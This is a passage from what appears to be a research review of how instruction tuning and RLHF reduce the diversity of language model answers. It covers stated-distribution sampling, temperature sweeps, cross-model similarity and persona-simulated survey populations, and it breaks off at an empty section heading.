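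In a controlled test of RLHF, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*). After each stage, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at T = 1. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF, in their word sequences and in their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

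Two of their results fit the simple explanation less well. They saw no meaningful drop in variety in models trained to follow general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and the replies were long. When they strengthened the KL penalty, variety fell further. The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite, since a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. As with the tied rewards in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, training in practice seems to narrow the answers more than its objective alone would.

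Later comparisons confirm that tuned models usually vary less than their base models, including at larger sizes. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They collected 1,500 integers between 0 and 10 from each model, which were supposed to be uniformly random. The base models gave 7 slightly more often than other numbers, and the tuned versions gave it far more often. By a chi-square measure, the tuned versions were at least roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base models. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the least affected. The 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

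Being predictable also makes models lose games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their probabilities. The large base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and the gap was 50 points for Meta's own tuned version.

### Requests to follow a stated distribution

A model may give narrow answers to a survey question because it lacks information about how people's answers are distributed. Jang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by putting the target distribution in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o for one answer drawn from that distribution and repeated each request in 200 separate calls at T = 1.

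| Requested | Returned in 200 calls |
|---|---|
| Always option 5 | 100% option 5 |
| 70/30 between two options | 100/0 |
| 50/30/20 | 98/2/1 (rounded) |
| Half 1, half 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% option 1 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | 100/0/0/0/0 |
| Equal shares of 1 to 5 | 94% on one option |

The instruction did affect GPT-4o's answers. The model never answered 2, 3 or 4 when told not to. When the researchers swapped the shares in the 70/30 request, all 200 answers moved from A to B, so the shares only determined which option received all the answers. Yet GPT-4o could describe such distributions accurately when asked.

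So many calls agreed because the logit gaps between the top two options were large, ranging from 3.75 to over 16 nats. Even the smallest gap, on the 50/30/20 request, makes the first option about 43 times as likely as the second. The request called for a ratio of 5 to 3, which is a gap of 0.51 nats.

These tests may overstate how far a model collapses on survey questions, which don't state a target distribution. In the same measurements, stating one made the answers narrower. For the 70/30 request, the gap was 6.5 nats without the instruction and 14.75 with it. For the 40/30/15/10/5 request, the top two options were tied without the instruction and more than 16 nats apart with it. The instruction may have this effect because most detailed instructions in the training data have one best response. The repeated persona questions, many of which always got the same answer, are closer to how researchers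 use the models.

GPT-4o also did badly when the prompt asked for something random. For an integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls and used only 15 of the 100 numbers. From 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85 percent of the time. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model never gave that answer, but it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by suppressing one token. Some of the favorites may come from human writing, because people also choose 7 too often when they try to be random.

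Having the model generate a random number before answering did not fix this. For the 70/30 target, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.70 and B otherwise. In 200 runs, all the numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule always gave A. On the target with five equal shares, the numbers varied more, but the final answer matched the number only 37.5 percent of the time. Telling the model about its bias or showing it 20 example draws didn't solve the problem either.

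Five other chat models had favorites too, though not equally strong ones:

| Model | Favorite integer from 1 to 100 | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% |

GPT-5.4 used 59 of the 100 numbers and came within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.13 of a 70/30 target, but it missed two uneven five-option targets by 0.35 and 0.50. Across the five models and five targets, 21 of 25 results were more than 0.20 from the target. The severity of collapse varies by model, so a result for GPT-4o may not hold for another model.

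### Base models and their tuned versions

OpenAI hasn't released the base model behind GPT-4o. To see what instruction tuning changes, Jang and colleagues used three open model families and five targets: equal shares of five options, a fair coin, 70/30, 40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10. These are the average TV distances from the targets:

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
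| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For comparison, a model that always gave the most likely option would average 0.54, and one that ignored the stated shares and chose evenly among the options would average 0.18. Tuned Qwen therefore collapsed as completely as a model can while still choosing the most likely option. The base models did about as well as a model choosing evenly.

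That makes the base models less impressive than they first appear in the table. All three missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. Much of their variety may come from spreading answers across the options regardless of the target, as with the base models that answered census questions almost uniformly. They partly followed the 70/30 request, with distances between 0.03 and 0.15, where choosing evenly would give 0.20. Tuned Llama came closer to that target, at 0.02, and is the only clear case in which tuning helped.

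A second run with a different random seed gave the same ordering of base and tuned models in every family. The two models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining, so neither of these alone can explain the severe collapse. The Mistral pair also shows that collapse doesn't require RLHF. But a tuned model has had more training than its base, and perhaps any further training would have the same effect.

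Qwen2.5-Coder controls for the effect of additional training. Its developers trained the same Qwen base model on trillions more tokens, without instruction tuning. The Coder model's average distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version, so more training alone doesn't cause the collapse.

The prompts were another difference between the models. The base models saw three worked examples before each question, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models saw only the question, in chat format. To hold the prompt fixed, the researchers changed the weights directly. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its tuned version gives the update that tuning made, and one can add back any multiple $\alpha$ of it:

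$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the base model, at $\alpha = 1$ the tuned model, and at $\alpha = 1.25$ a model pushed a quarter further in the same direction. OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training, and the test used its supervised stage. With the worked examples in every prompt, the average distances were:

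| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to supervised | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance rises with the size of the update even though the prompt stays the same, so the prompt format can't be the main cause. The fully tuned Qwen model scored 0.459 with this prompt and 0.540 in chat format, which suggests that the format still contributed roughly a quarter of the gap between base and tuned Qwen.

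The average probability of Qwen's top answer rose from 0.59 in the base model to 0.85 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.95 at $\alpha = 1.25$. Pushing weights past the released model could have damaged it, which would also make it miss its targets, but we would expect a damaged model to give more scattered answers.

All these matched pairs have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger chat models also collapse in the tests, but without their base models nobody can measure how much of the collapse tuning added. West and Potts partly fill this gap with their 70-billion-parameter pairs, but their integer test has only one target, the uniform distribution, so a base model that spreads its answers evenly for any reason will do well.

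### Which stage of training narrows the answers

On the same five targets, OLMo-2 moved further away at every stage:

| OLMo-2 stage | Average TV distance |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

This rules out a single late stage, such as reinforcement learning, as the only cause. But each stage starts from the result of the one before, so the change at each stage doesn't measure what that method would do on its own. The last change is the smallest, at 0.031, perhaps because reinforcement learning removes little variety or because little was left to remove. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

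*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows how much the order of training and the training data affect diversity. It follows Olmo 3, a newer model family, along three routes from the same base model. The "Think" version learned to write out its reasoning from examples by two teacher models, the "Instruct" version trained on a broader mix of examples, and "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' sentence embeddings were. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

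| Route | Supervised | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Both full routes lost about two thirds of the variety, but at different stages. The supervised stage caused most of the loss on the Think route, and the researchers link this to its narrow source of examples. The Instruct model started from the supervised Think model, so its training on broader examples restored some of the lost variety. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' argument that supervised fine-tuning reproduces the spread of its examples.

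The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always destroy variety. Its rewards came largely from tasks such as mathematics and code, where many answers earn the same reward and such ties, in theory, don't reduce variety. The outcome still depends on the task. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning on the Instruct route removed 37 percent of the base model's variety.

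Less variety can also mean fewer mistakes. On one set of programming problems, only 38 percent of the lost variety came from narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from errors that disappeared. On a test of following precise instructions, the share from narrowing among correct answers was 83 percent. Opinion questions have no wrong answers, so a drop in errors cannot justify the loss of variety there.

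The test closest to opinion research used PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics. The Think model lost 78 percent of its variety in this test, but its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, according to an automatic measure of logical conflict. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different opinions or was incoherent. The Instruct model's answers became more alike in both wording and position.

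Different measures can give different results for the same model. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. A survey that reads one option letter depends on next-token variety, while a survey with free-text answers depends on variety in whole outputs.

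### Open-ended answers

Free-text questions have no stated target, so researchers compare the answers with one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models and reported 25 models in detail. They measured the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings are identical.

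At T = 1, the average similarity of a single model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. At T = 2, with a filter called min-p that removes very unlikely tokens, 61 percent of response pairs still exceeded 0.8.

Responses from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This suggests that mixing models from several companies may add little variety to a panel.

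Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range as a guide to the scale, not as a proper baseline for judging a score of 0.8. Two answers to the same request naturally share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used some of the original responses to measure pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The 61 percent under min-p is still two to three times as high. Some of the repetition is therefore real, but a good part of the headline similarity comes from the shared request.

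The same correction applies to a second measure. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses from 25 models and found that they came from about eight models. The number would be one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The figure of eight is evidence that the models' responses overlap, but the models are still distinguishable.

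Counting ideas directly shows the lack of diversity more clearly than embeddings do. When 43 of the original models were asked for a metaphor involving time, 90 percent of responses compared it to a river and 4.5 percent to a thief, the second most common choice. In a new sample from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5 percent of responses used the river. The average similarity within each of these models across twelve topics was also about 0.8, so the problem persists in newer models.

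People also like the river metaphor, and nobody knows what share of them would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site to find out, but didn't use the replies because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Poetry allows a rough comparison with human writing. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. Counting each word once per poem, the most common 1 percent of each model's content words made up 46 to 62 percent of its word occurrences, compared with 25 percent in 1,442 published human poems. Part of that difference probably comes from the size of the collections, because a larger collection contains many more rare words, so its top 1 percent includes more of the common ones. Published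 poets are also likely to be more inventive than the public. Each model had a large vocabulary, including thousands of rhyming words, but used most of those words rarely.

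## Experiments that raise the sampling temperature

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that, at T = 1 and with no tokens filtered out, the share of runs in which a model picks an option converges to the average probability the model gives that option when it chooses. A thousand runs therefore give a good estimate of the model's probabilities, however far those are from the human shares. Since a temperature of 1 has no special connection with how people answer, experiments can test whether a higher temperature brings the model's answers closer to people's.

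### Survey answers at higher temperatures

GPT-4o's answers to survey questions varied little across repeated runs, even at a higher temperature. Jang and colleagues gave it five-point questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a one-sentence persona stating race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran every combination of 20 questions and five personas 50 times. At T = 1, the average entropy within a combination was 0.145 nats, or 9 percent of the maximum for five options. At T = 1.5, entropy was 0.069 nats higher, at about 13 percent of the maximum, and the total variation distance from the Pew respondents' answers was 0.015 lower.

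A second sweep used 13 questions with 100 personas each:

| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV distance from Pew answers | 0.490 | 0.479 | 0.471 | 0.463 |

Other runs of the same 13 questions at T = 1 gave 0.481 and 0.489, so repeating the experiment can move the result by 0.01. The improvement is very small but probably real, because the distance falls at every step and the 20-question test also shows an improvement. The researchers also varied top-p, a filter that keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The distance stayed between 0.482 and 0.493, as expected, since the filter can only remove options.

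Raising the temperature does little because GPT-4o's logit gaps are large. On one of the two-option requests, the gap is 6.5 nats, so the second answer gets 0.15 percent of draws at T = 1, 1.3 percent at T = 1.5, and 3.7 percent at T = 2, the highest value OpenAI's interface accepted for this model.

Changing the temperature from 0 to 2 made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B's ratings in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026). The model and 108 people read statements such as "Mike can bake a cake" with "even" or "only" added, then rated the person's ability from 1 to 5. People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". At T = 1, Llama's averaged 1.41 for "even", and all 2,400 of its "only" ratings were 5. The temperature test used a subset of the sentences, and the ratings stayed highly stable throughout. For another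 answer to appear less than once in 20 draws at T = 2, its log-probability at T = 1 must be at least about 5.9 nats below the top answer's. The task concerns word meaning rather than opinion, but it shows that temperature can have little effect when a model strongly favors one answer.

Temperature had a clearer effect on a smaller model. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) made Microsoft's Phi-3 answer as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They compared a persona prompt with OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions that its developers fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. The models answered each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of values, 500 times. The table gives variance on a scale from 0 to 1. Distance from the human answers is the Wasserstein distance as a fraction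 of the scale's length, or the TV distance where the options have no order.

| Temperature | Persona prompt: variance | Persona prompt: distance | OpinionGPT: variance | OpinionGPT: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.068 | 0.235 | 0.104 | 0.223 |
| 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.230 | 0.106 | 0.214 |
| 0.8 | 0.073 | 0.224 | 0.108 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.198 |
| 1.0 | 0.078 | 0.213 | 0.112 | 0.192 |

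Both models improved with each increase in temperature, but persona-prompted Phi-3 remained under-dispersed throughout, and its variance at T = 1 was well below OpinionGPT's at T = 0.6. Invalid answers also increased markedly, especially for OpinionGPT. At T = 0.9, they already made up 5 to 6 percent of the persona-prompted replies and 6 to 14 percent of OpinionGPT's, compared with at most 3 percent among the human respondents. The sweep stops at T = 1, so it shows the effects of sampling below that temperature but not above it.

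At T = 0.9, OpinionGPT's variance was often higher than the human variance. Its distance from the human answers still kept falling as its variance rose, so a closer match in variance can't fully explain the improvement. A higher temperature may have helped by making the model choose some options it hadn't been choosing.

Part of the measured variance also comes from the order of the answer options rather than from opinion. Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scale in half of the samples because Phi-3 tends to pick options near the end of the list. With personas, its average answer was about 0.47 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed order, after conversion to the same scale. Mixing two halves whose averages differ by 0.21 adds at least 0.011 to the variance, or about a seventh of the variance of 0.075 measured at T = 0.9.

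### Noise in one respondent and differences between respondents

Brousse and Radpour point out that repeated runs of a model vary around one judgment, while people also differ in how they interpret a sentence. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) based two tests on that distinction.

The first test used word–color associations. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen the color they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", from 88 color chips. Each person did this twice per word, so researchers could measure both the distance between one person's two choices and the distance between different people's choices. These distances would be equal on average if everyone drew from the same distribution, however random the choices were, but the distance between people is larger if their distributions differ. Murthy and colleagues scored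 each word by the absolute gap between the two distances, averaged over people and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The human average over all words was 15.82.

The study used the models to simulate 150 people, each giving two colors for each of 199 words as six-digit color codes. When only the temperature changes, all 150 simulated people have the same prompt, so they differ only by chance. A higher temperature should increase both distances. It can still raise the score somewhat, because the score uses the absolute gap between them for each simulated person, and chance alone makes that gap larger than zero.

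The second test used similarity judgments about animals and US politicians, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method grouped respondents with similar judgments and estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of, say, a finch. Among human respondents, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

The researchers ran ten open models with 7 billion parameters at their default temperatures (0.7 to 1.0), at 1.5 and at 2.0. Separately, at the default temperature, they put one of three kinds of text before the question:

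- a persona with randomly chosen race, gender, hometown, state, age and occupation
- the first sentence of a random Wikipedia article that wasn't about a person
- the words of such a sentence in shuffled order

The unrelated and shuffled sentences added more diversity than personas or temperature. In a regression on the color scores, changing the text before the question had a coefficient of 0.294, compared with 0.093 for changing the temperature. Both are much smaller than the human score of 15.82, which none of the models reached. For abstract words, people chose many colors, while the models mostly gave a few, such as gold for "fame" and green for "jealousy". But for "skin", some models gave a wider range of colors than the human participants, who mostly chose light tones.

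Adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt changes the scores of the possible answers, so it can change which answer scores highest. Raising the temperature can't do this. The added sentence also gives each simulated person a different starting point, which tends to raise this measure. But a random encyclopedia sentence has no connection to a particular person's view of chalk or obligation, so the extra differences are arbitrary. Personas added less variation than these sentences did, which is a poor result for personas, though their traits were random and the researchers didn't match them to the human participants.

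On the similarity judgments, most models again showed far less diversity than people. A few reached the human level, so the paper's conclusion that no model did is slightly too strong. The two remedies had even smaller effects here, 0.019 for the text before the question and −0.018 for temperature, so a higher temperature slightly reduced the estimated diversity. The models also generally showed no more diversity in their judgments of politicians than of animals.

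Two randomly chosen people were as likely to agree as to disagree about a concept, and simulated people agreed no more often than that. Yet the clustering method found few distinct concepts behind the simulated people's disagreement, so in this test the models produced roughly as much variation as humans but without the same structure.

The ten models formed five pairs, each with one model that had preference training on human or AI judgments (the "aligned" model) and one that hadn't. Aligned models were generally less diverse, with regression coefficients of −0.495 for colors and −0.079 for similarity, but the Gemma pair was an exception when the temperature changed. Murthy and colleagues dropped the only base model, Llama 2, from both tests because it gave too many invalid answers, so the remaining evidence mostly concerns what preference training adds to instruction tuning. This evidence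 agrees with the OLMo-2 results, in which diversity narrowed further at the preference stage.

### Relations between answers

In a realistic simulated population, answers should also correlate with each other as they do among real people. If conscientious people tend to score higher on some other trait, simulated conscientious people should too. Lee and Wang tested this by building personas from real people's answers to one questionnaire and having each persona complete a second. Across 40 people, they correlated the real scores on the first questionnaire with the simulated scores on the second. They then compared this correlation with the one in a panel of 2,058 people. The table gives the average error over six pairs of questionnaires.

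| Model | Default temperature | Error at default | Error at +0.2 | Error at +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.8 | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

The error grew at every step in all three models. A correlation from only 40 people has a standard error of up to about 0.16, but six increases out of six are unlikely to be due to chance.

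Random noise would produce this result. If independent noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$ joins simulated scores that had variance $\sigma^2$, their correlation with anything else shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_n^2}}$$

For example, noise that doubles the variance reduces a correlation of 0.50 to 0.35. If the simulated correlations had been too strong at first, some noise would have reduced the errors. The errors grew instead, which suggests that most of the correlations were already too weak or had the wrong sign.

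Lee and Wang conclude that raising the temperature is no substitute for giving the model a real person's answers, which widened the range of its responses with no change in temperature. The temperature sweep supports this conclusion for correlations between answers. It doesn't measure spread, so the answers may well have become more varied as the correlations got worse.

In the Phi-3 comparison, too, OpinionGPT gave more varied answers than the persona prompts and was closer to people on single questions, but it did not better reproduce the relationships between questions. Williams and colleagues calculated how the ten groups' average answers to each pair of questions moved together, and compared the resulting pattern with the human one. The correlation was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the persona prompts, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human respondents. The comparison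 used a single temperature, so it shows only that a better spread on each question need not bring a better pattern, not that temperature damages the pattern.

### Business experiments in which higher temperatures helped

The best evidence for raising the temperature comes from operations management, the study of decisions about stock, supply and pricing. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, simulated nine published experiments that other researchers had recently repeated with new human participants. In most, participants act as managers and choose order quantities, bids, prices or forecasts over many rounds.

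The models often reproduced the original findings, but their answers varied too little. In one experiment, participants decided how much stock to order before knowing the demand. People's orders covered a wide range, while even the strongest models' orders clustered on a few values. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in standard deviation between its answers and people's accounted for more than 70 percent of the Wasserstein distance in four of the nine experiments.

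The temperature sweep used Qwen-32B at nine settings from 0.5 to 4.0, combined with filters that remove unlikely tokens, and took more than four million model calls. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied and generally reduced their distance from the human data. With the best combination of temperature and filter for each experiment, the distance was 12 to 76 percent lower than at the default settings. For the smaller Qwen-7B, the reduction was 4 to 51 percent. In most of the experiments, Qwen-32B with tuned sampling settings matched the much larger Qwen-72B or GPT-4 at their default settings.

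In six of the nine experiments, the share of completed runs that reproduced the original result was similar across temperatures, so the extra randomness mostly didn't obscure the findings. In an experiment on queues, Qwen-32B did badly at the default temperature but matched the original results at a higher one. This improvement is much larger than any in the survey sweeps.

The form of the task probably explains some of the difference. A one-digit survey answer depends on a single draw. In these experiments, the model could write up to 300 words around its number, and later prompts included its earlier decisions. An unusual early choice therefore changes the later prompts, so two runs can diverge over successive rounds, unlike repeated answers to one survey question. The Wasserstein distance also suits quantities because it counts an order of 14 as close to a human order of 15.

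Above T = 1.5, though, the share of runs that produced usable numbers often dropped sharply. The researchers excluded a run if three attempts at an answer failed, so the improved distances describe only the remaining runs. In a related test, Llama 3.3 70B tended to give extreme answers at high temperatures, which put it very far from the human data.

The best temperature also varied by experiment. Qwen-32B matched Qwen-72B at T = 3.0 in a pricing experiment but needed 3.5 or 4.0 in an auction experiment. The researchers found these values by comparing the simulated answers with human ones, which someone simulating a new experiment wouldn't have. A low distance between the simulated and human distributions doesn't show where the variation comes from. Human orders vary because managers differ from one another and because each manager changes course between rounds, and the pooled distribution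 doesn't separate the two.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Some commercial models don't allow users to raise the temperature. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, accepted only T = 1 in 2024, as did GPT-5 at its release in August 2025. GPT-5.2 accepted other values only with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's Claude models with extended thinking, a mode in which they reason at length before answering, didn't allow temperature changes while it was on. These rules differ between versions and modes, so researchers have to check them for the exact model they use.

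With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 also did not return token probabilities, so researchers could not apply their own temperature afterwards. The temperature sweeps suggest that this matters little for one-word survey answers. It could matter more for long tasks with many rounds, like the business experiments. Open-weight models avoid the restriction because whoever runs the model controls the sampling.

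## Experiments that vary the persona

Persona prompts could add spread to a model's answers within each persona or between personas. The spread within a persona is easy to test by giving the model the same persona and question many times.

### The same persona, fifty times over

When Jang and colleagues ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each at T = 1, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 percent of the combinations. For 80 percent, a single answer made up more than 90 percent of the calls. People with matching descriptions agree much less. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hwang and colleagues (2023), in which pairs of people with the same basic demographics had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

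The full test put 100 Pew questions to 100 personas each, with one call per pair. The pooled answers had a total variation (TV) distance of 0.459 from the Pew respondents' answers. All the personas came from one Pew survey and the questions from several, so the simulated sample might have contained the wrong mix of people. To check, Jang and colleagues drew 100 of the actual respondents to each question and described them with the same six attributes. The distance was then 0.484. The difference may be chance, but matching clearly didn't help. In the silicon sampling formula, a better $P(B)$, the mix of people, made no difference, so the error lies in $P(V \mid B)$, the model's answers for people of a given kind.

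The model gave more varied answers with the same personas when the researchers varied the rest of the prompt. Each call used a random combination of one of four option orders, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three positions for the persona. With no extra calls, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The average entropy within a persona rose by 0.417 nats, about six times the gain from raising the temperature to 1.5. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

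Shuffling the options can produce variety that doesn't reflect any opinion, as in the census test of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, so a lower distance alone proves little. But the gap between Democratic and Republican personas also became more realistic. Its correlation with the real gap across questions rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and its direction was correct on 76 percent of questions, up from 64 percent. Some of the added variation therefore reflects real differences between groups. Shuffling is still an odd remedy, because it relies on the model changing its answer when the options change order, which survey researchers would treat as an error in a human respondent.

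### A thousand personas and one personality test

If each persona gives nearly the same answer every time, the spread has to come from differences between personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Xiao and colleagues who analyzed preference training) tested how much richly described personas differ. The researchers combined 26 attributes at random, including age, country, politics, hobbies and physical appearance, and discarded incomplete or contradictory combinations, which left 1,144 personas. Eight instruction-tuned models then answered the Big Five Inventory as each persona, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5 that measure five personality traits. For comparison, the researchers used answers to the same statements from 2,058 Americans.

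Xiao and colleagues treated each person's 44 ratings as a point in a 44-dimensional space. They drew a ball around each real person, just large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbors, and measured coverage as the share of balls containing at least one simulated person. Simulated people can fall within many of the balls and still form clumps with large gaps between them, so the researchers also computed the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters.

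Dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which the points vary, estimated from how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. If all 44 answers depended on one underlying score, the points would lie along a curve and the estimate would be close to 1. The last column of the table is the effective number of answer options, $1/\sum p^2$, which is 1 when everyone picks the same option and 5 when all five are equally popular.

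| Population | Coverage | Clustering | Dimensionality | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

Qwen3-4B's answers were close to those of most real people, but they varied in only half as many directions as the human answers. Suchecki and Florès say that simulated answers should have similar dimensionality to human answers if they are random draws from the people a persona describes. Seven of the eight models had far lower dimensionality than the human answers.

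The exception was MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model. Judged only on clustering and dimensionality, it was the best of the eight models, but its answers lay almost entirely outside the region where people's answers fall. Xiao and colleagues also had every persona introduce itself three times in free text. For MiniMax, only 17 percent of the variation in language came from differences between personas. The rest came from differences between the same persona's three attempts and was mostly noise.

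Training a model to play characters doesn't seem to make a population of those characters more realistic. CoSER-Llama-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B with further training on characters from literature, used only the ratings 1, 3 and 5, and 84 percent of its answers were 3. The extra training cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Similar training on Qwen3-32B cut coverage from 0.64 to 0.56, and a version that also had reinforcement learning had coverage of 0.38.

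Larger samples didn't close the gap either. The researchers computed the measures on random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas. The human figures leveled off quickly as the sample grew, while the models' coverage and dimensionality rose slowly and stayed far lower, and their clustering got worse. We'd expect this if most attributes have little effect on the answers. The personas' descriptions set each of the five traits at low, neutral or high. If those settings alone determined a model's answers, it could produce at most $3^5 = 243$ different sets of answers, however many personas it simulated.

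The three-level settings also make the test somewhat unfair, since real people aren't simply high or low on a trait, and a model that followed the descriptions exactly would produce clusters. But the settings probably don't explain all of the clustering, because Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it was given profiles of the 2,058 real participants.

The personas came from many countries, while the human reference was American. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because a worldwide population would be harder to cover. But the mismatch could also lower the coverage, because accurately simulated people from elsewhere might answer differently from Americans. It doesn't easily explain why the models' answers vary in so few directions. The study included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the numbers may not apply to them. Switching off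 Qwen3-32B's reasoning changed little.

The amount of collapse also depended heavily on the task, so a model that passes a diversity check on one questionnaire could easily fail another. On 131 moral scenarios, CoSER-Llama-8B used the widest range of answers of any model, with 4.27 effective options. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, used only 1.20 and gave all 1,144 personas the same answer on 17 scenarios. The personas' political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's moral ratings. The scenarios had no human comparison, but that is very low for a trait that dominates many simulated opinion surveys.

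The free-text introductions hint at which attributes models drop. On average, 89 percent mentioned the persona's gender and 86 percent its country, but only 30 percent mentioned age and 23 percent social class. People don't usually mention their class when they introduce themselves, so these rates are weak evidence about whether class affects a model's answers to survey questions.

### Personas that follow their instructions too well

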